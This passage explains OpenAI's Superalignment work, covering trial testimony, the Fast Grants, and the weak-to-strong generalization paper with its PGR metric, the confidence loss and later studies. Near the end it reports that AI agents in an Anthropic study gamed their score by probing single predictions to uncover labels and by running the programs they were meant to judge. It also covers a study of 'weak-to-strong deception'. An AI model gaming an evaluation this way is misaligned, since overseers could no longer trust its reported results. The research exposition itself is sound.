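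At the trial, Sutskever said that the team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, also testified that it would be difficult for OpenAI to achieve its mission without the kind of work the two teams did. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she learned at the end of 2024 that both teams had been closed, but Kahn had described Superalignment's closure in May 2024, when it happened.

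OpenAI's lawyers asked Campbell whether she understood that developing AI took enormous amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products needed it but said the mission did not necessarily need it. Leike had assumed in his plan that alignment research, at least, would.

The advisory jury sided with OpenAI. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported that the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims. Musk's suit alleged that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so the outcome does not settle whether the company kept its promise on computing power.

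### The Superalignment Fast Grants

On 14 December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return, OpenAI launched a $10 million grant programme for outside researchers in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's announcement, *Superalignment Fast Grants*, set out awards of between $100,000 and $2 million for academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. The announcement lists Sutskever, Leike and Burns among its contributors, although by Kahn's account Sutskever was no longer working at the company.

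The grant budget would have covered five of the largest awards or a hundred of the smallest. Farrow and Marantz valued the compute pledge at a billion dollars, about a hundred times the grant budget. A fellow with $75,000 for research costs could not train anything like GPT-4, so the fellowships suited research that could be done with smaller models.

OpenAI made the same appeal to grant applicants that Leike had made to job applicants. They needed no experience of alignment, and the company especially wanted to support people who were new to it. It described the field as young, with "lots of low-hanging fruit". Its forecast was slightly longer than in July, when it had said superintelligence "could arrive this decade". It now said superintelligence could arrive within the next ten years.

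Applications closed in February 2024. OpenAI promised to answer within four weeks of the deadline, so applicants could expect a decision by March, about two months before the company dissolved the team.

Most of the topics came from the team's plan. OpenAI wanted work on scalable oversight, robustness and interpretability, including a possible AI lie detector. It also invited proposals on honesty, better tests, and whether the reasoning a model writes down reflects how it reached its answer. Weak-to-strong generalization, the question of how a strong model behaves when it learns from a weaker supervisor, was at the top of the list. OpenAI published its first results on this question the same day.

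## The weak-to-strong generalization paper

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the Superalignment team's first paper, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether people's flawed supervision could still bring out the full capabilities of a much smarter model. No such model existed to test this directly, so they used a small language model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

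The researchers had reasons to expect either success or failure. Training pushes the strong model to match its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, so it might only learn to imitate the supervisor. But a large pretrained model has probably already learned much of what a task requires. One that can write complicated code, for example, should have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the supervisor only has to show the model which task to do, without teaching it how.

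### From easy tasks to hard ones

In the summer of 2023, Leike described a slightly different version of the experiment on AXRP. Burns's group was splitting existing datasets into easy problems, which a small model got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The group wanted to raise a large model's accuracy on the whole dataset. If training on easy problems worked as well as training on hard ones, people would need to supervise only work they could check. Leike also wanted to train one model this way and another with scalable oversight, then have the two models check each other's answers.

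Burns and colleagues reported mixed results for this "easy-to-hard generalization". They trained models on correct answers to easy chess puzzles, with maximum difficulty ratings ranging from 800 to 1,300. The models improved on average, often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated 2,000 or more, they did no better than without the training, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well, but adding harder examples generally helped. Since every label was correct, the supervisor's mistakes cannot explain the difference.

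### Three training runs

In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on the true answers to half of a dataset and have it label the other half. They then fine-tune a large model on all of these weak labels, including the wrong ones. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on true answers to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. They call this score the strong ceiling.

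The three scores give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the small model scores 60% accuracy, the large model trained on its labels scores 72%, and the large model trained on true answers scores 80%. The student has gained 12 of the 20 points between its supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

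All the models in the main experiments belonged to the GPT-4 family. They shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, but the largest was pretrained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. The paper's "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself.

### Results of plain fine-tuning

The researchers tried three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard language tests, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science, which they converted into two-way choices. Students recovered more than 20% of the gap even when vastly larger than their supervisors. The share grew with the size of the student and often exceeded 50% for the largest, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to supervise still larger models.

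Chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best next move, showed the opposite trend. Students recovered over 40% of the gap when they were only slightly larger than their supervisors, but almost none of it with the weakest supervisors. Some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

The third task, the closest to OpenAI's own work, was to train reward models on the comparisons of answers that the company used for ChatGPT. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when their supervisors were not much smaller than they were. RLHF depends on reward models, so Burns and colleagues concluded that it would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They measured how accurately the reward models predicted human preferences but did not train a language model against them. Such training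 could expose further weaknesses as the language model learned to seek high scores.

### Three improvements

The most successful improvement was an extra term in the training objective, the confidence loss. It reinforces the student's own predictions, even where they contradict the supervisor:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

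Here *f*(*x*) is the student's probability of "true" on example *x*, and *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*) is the supervisor's. The term *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold *t*. CE stands for cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions that differ from their target. The weight *α* starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, reaching 0.75 for the largest students.

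Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true and the student gives it 90%. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 30%. With *α* at 0.75 and the student's prediction rounded up to 1, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 82.5%. The student can therefore keep a prediction that differs from its supervisor's, but the method will also strengthen confident predictions that are wrong.

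The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. According to OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the post announcing the paper, GPT-4 trained this way by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. But the method slightly harmed smaller students and did not work on the ChatGPT preference data. It also set the threshold so that half of each batch counted as true, which suits balanced two-way questions but not tasks with open-ended answers.

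Bootstrapping replaces one large step with several small ones. The smallest model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. With two intermediate models, this clearly improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. It helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. That makes sense, because small steps help when a wide gap between models lowers the PGR, and in those two settings it did not. OpenAI's plan for superintelligence relied on a similar chain of models, which the experiment clearly supported only in chess.

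For reward modelling, Burns and colleagues had more success with generative fine-tuning. Before giving the student any weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human preferences. The aim was to make the relevant concepts more prominent inside the model. This raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training, but most of the gap remained. People or stronger models had written some of the answers in those conversations, so the text may have given the student help that the weak supervisor could not.

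### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student that fits its supervisor's labels perfectly has a PGR of zero, so training for too long can erase its gains over the supervisor. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose as it learned the task, then fell as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen all the training data once.

On language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the true answers peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end. Burns and colleagues called this "cheating" because finding the peak requires true answers, and the experiment is meant to represent a situation in which nobody has them. They used it only to measure the harm done by training past the peak. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels is a valid method, but it left the PGR 10 points lower than stopping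 at the true peak. The confidence loss reduced the harm without needing any true answers.

How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. The researchers made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different errors, and the PGR varied widely. Random errors did little harm, because a student can average them out. If each label is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority among 25 similar examples is right about 98% of the time. But if the supervisor gets all 25 wrong for the same reason, the majority is wrong too, and adding similar examples will not help.

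### How far the analogy holds

The first of the two main weaknesses the paper acknowledges is therefore serious. Future models will learn from enormous amounts of human writing and will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small language models. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, which may make the results look better than they would with human supervisors.

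Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case in which each question included a sentence stating the weak model's answer, so the student could easily copy it. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05, although a few tasks still showed a real gain. The test shows that the main results depend on the weak model being hard to imitate, though people's errors would presumably be harder to predict than an answer printed in the question.

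The other weakness is that GPT-4's pretraining data contained many human-level answers to questions like those in the tests, whereas a superhuman model's most important knowledge may never have appeared in any text and could be harder to draw out. For the largest models, a prompt with five correctly answered examples worked about as well as fine-tuning on many of the language tasks, which suggests that much of what the students recovered was already easy to draw out.

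To address this, the researchers ran an image classification test. The student used DINO models, which had learned from images without labels, and the supervisor was the much older AlexNet. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the best student 64.2%, and the same student trained on true labels 74.9%, which gives a PGR of about 0.42. So a weak supervisor can draw out knowledge that a model learned without labels. People recognise everyday objects well, though, and the test provides little evidence about knowledge that no human has.

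The paper's broader plan also rested on assumptions that the experiments did not test. One was that a pretrained model would have no long-term goals and so would not deceive its trainers. Another was that people could safely align a superhuman AI researcher without first settling hard questions about human values. Even if that is true, the AI might later have to deal with those questions itself, and people would have no obvious way to check whether it had extended their values correctly.

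### When the student beats the teacher

Since then, theorists have worked out when the effect occurs in models simple enough to analyse. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) proves that in linear regression, where a model fits a weighted sum to data, a student can beat its teacher even when the student is no more powerful, but only if the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a certain range. With too few examples, the student does not learn enough, and with too many, it also learns the teacher's noise.

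Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a pattern in small neural networks that closely matches the overfitting OpenAI observed. Given plenty of data, the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, but further training can make the student worse. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), limiting the student's training helps by keeping it from fitting the noisiest part of what the teacher provides.

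*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) shows that, under some conditions, the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error to a tenth cuts the student's to a hundredth. It also identifies conditions under which there is no improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that making the student's predictions more confident can help, which gives some theoretical support to the confidence loss.

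In several of these results, the student outperforms the teacher because something stops it from copying the teacher completely. This helps explain the 2023 findings, but it gives little reassurance about human supervisors, because filtering out noise does not remove a misconception that all the raters share.

### Tests on open models

OpenAI released code for the experiments, and other researchers have since run them on models that anyone can download. For example, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) used newer open models and the confidence loss to study how the gain depends on the similarity between supervisor and student.

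In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) obtained some of the strongest results by discarding labels that were probably wrong. They trained a small network to read the weak model's internal activations and estimate whether each of its answers was correct. The student then learned only from the most trusted answers. OpenAI had tried keeping only the labels the supervisor was most confident in, but this helped only when the labels were very poor.

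In one test by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, the supervisor answered 52.6% of general knowledge questions correctly. The largest student scored 79.4% before any fine-tuning, 86.0% after training on randomly chosen weak labels, 87.1% with trusted weak labels and 87.0% with true answers. Training on trusted weak labels therefore worked as well as training on true answers. But PGR has a flaw, because it measures progress from the supervisor's score and ignores what the student could already do. The student would have had a PGR of 0.78 before any fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoided this by measuring progress from the student's score before fine-tuning.

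Their method needs true answers to some related questions to train the network that judges trust. It worked when the new questions had the same format as the old ones, but was less reliable when the type of task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. People supervising a superintelligence would have true answers only for work they could check, so they would have to rely on this kind of transfer.

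### Errors the supervisor cannot see

A high average score can hide mistakes in cases that nobody is able to check. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained strong open models to recognise harmful answers using a weak model's labels, while also rewarding them for a conflicting goal, such as helpfulness. The conflicting goal caused the strong models to misjudge the harmfulness of some answers they would otherwise have got right. The researchers counted how many of these errors fell on cases that the strong model could judge correctly and the weak one could not.

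Yang and colleagues found such losses in all their settings, and the share grew as the gap between the models widened. Adding an intermediate model helped somewhat. They called the losses "weak-to-strong deception", but they measured where the errors fell, not whether the model was trying to hide them. The practical problem is the same either way, because the supervisor cannot see those errors. A supervisor with bad aims might also pass those aims on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) lists this risk among its limitations but does not test it.

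### AI agents take on the problem

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents this same problem in a study of automated research. The supervisor and student were small open models, and the main task was to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, similar to the task on which OpenAI's methods had done worst. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Leike worked on both this study and the 2023 paper.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel and sharing their findings, reached 0.97 after five days. Wen and colleagues put the cost at about $18,000. One of the agents' methods searched the student's activations for a direction that separated true from false, then gave more weight to examples where that direction agreed with the weak label.

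The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR score calculated from the true answers, an advantage that people supervising a superintelligence would lack. Selecting methods by this score has the same flaw as stopping training at the true peak. Some agents exploited the score by changing one prediction at a time and watching the result, which revealed the correct label. Others ignored the supervisor and ran the computer programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic said it detected and disqualified such entries.

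Tests on other data are therefore better evidence than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not found a good way to draw out the larger model's preferences, since they had tried only a forced choice between two answers, without letting the model reason first.
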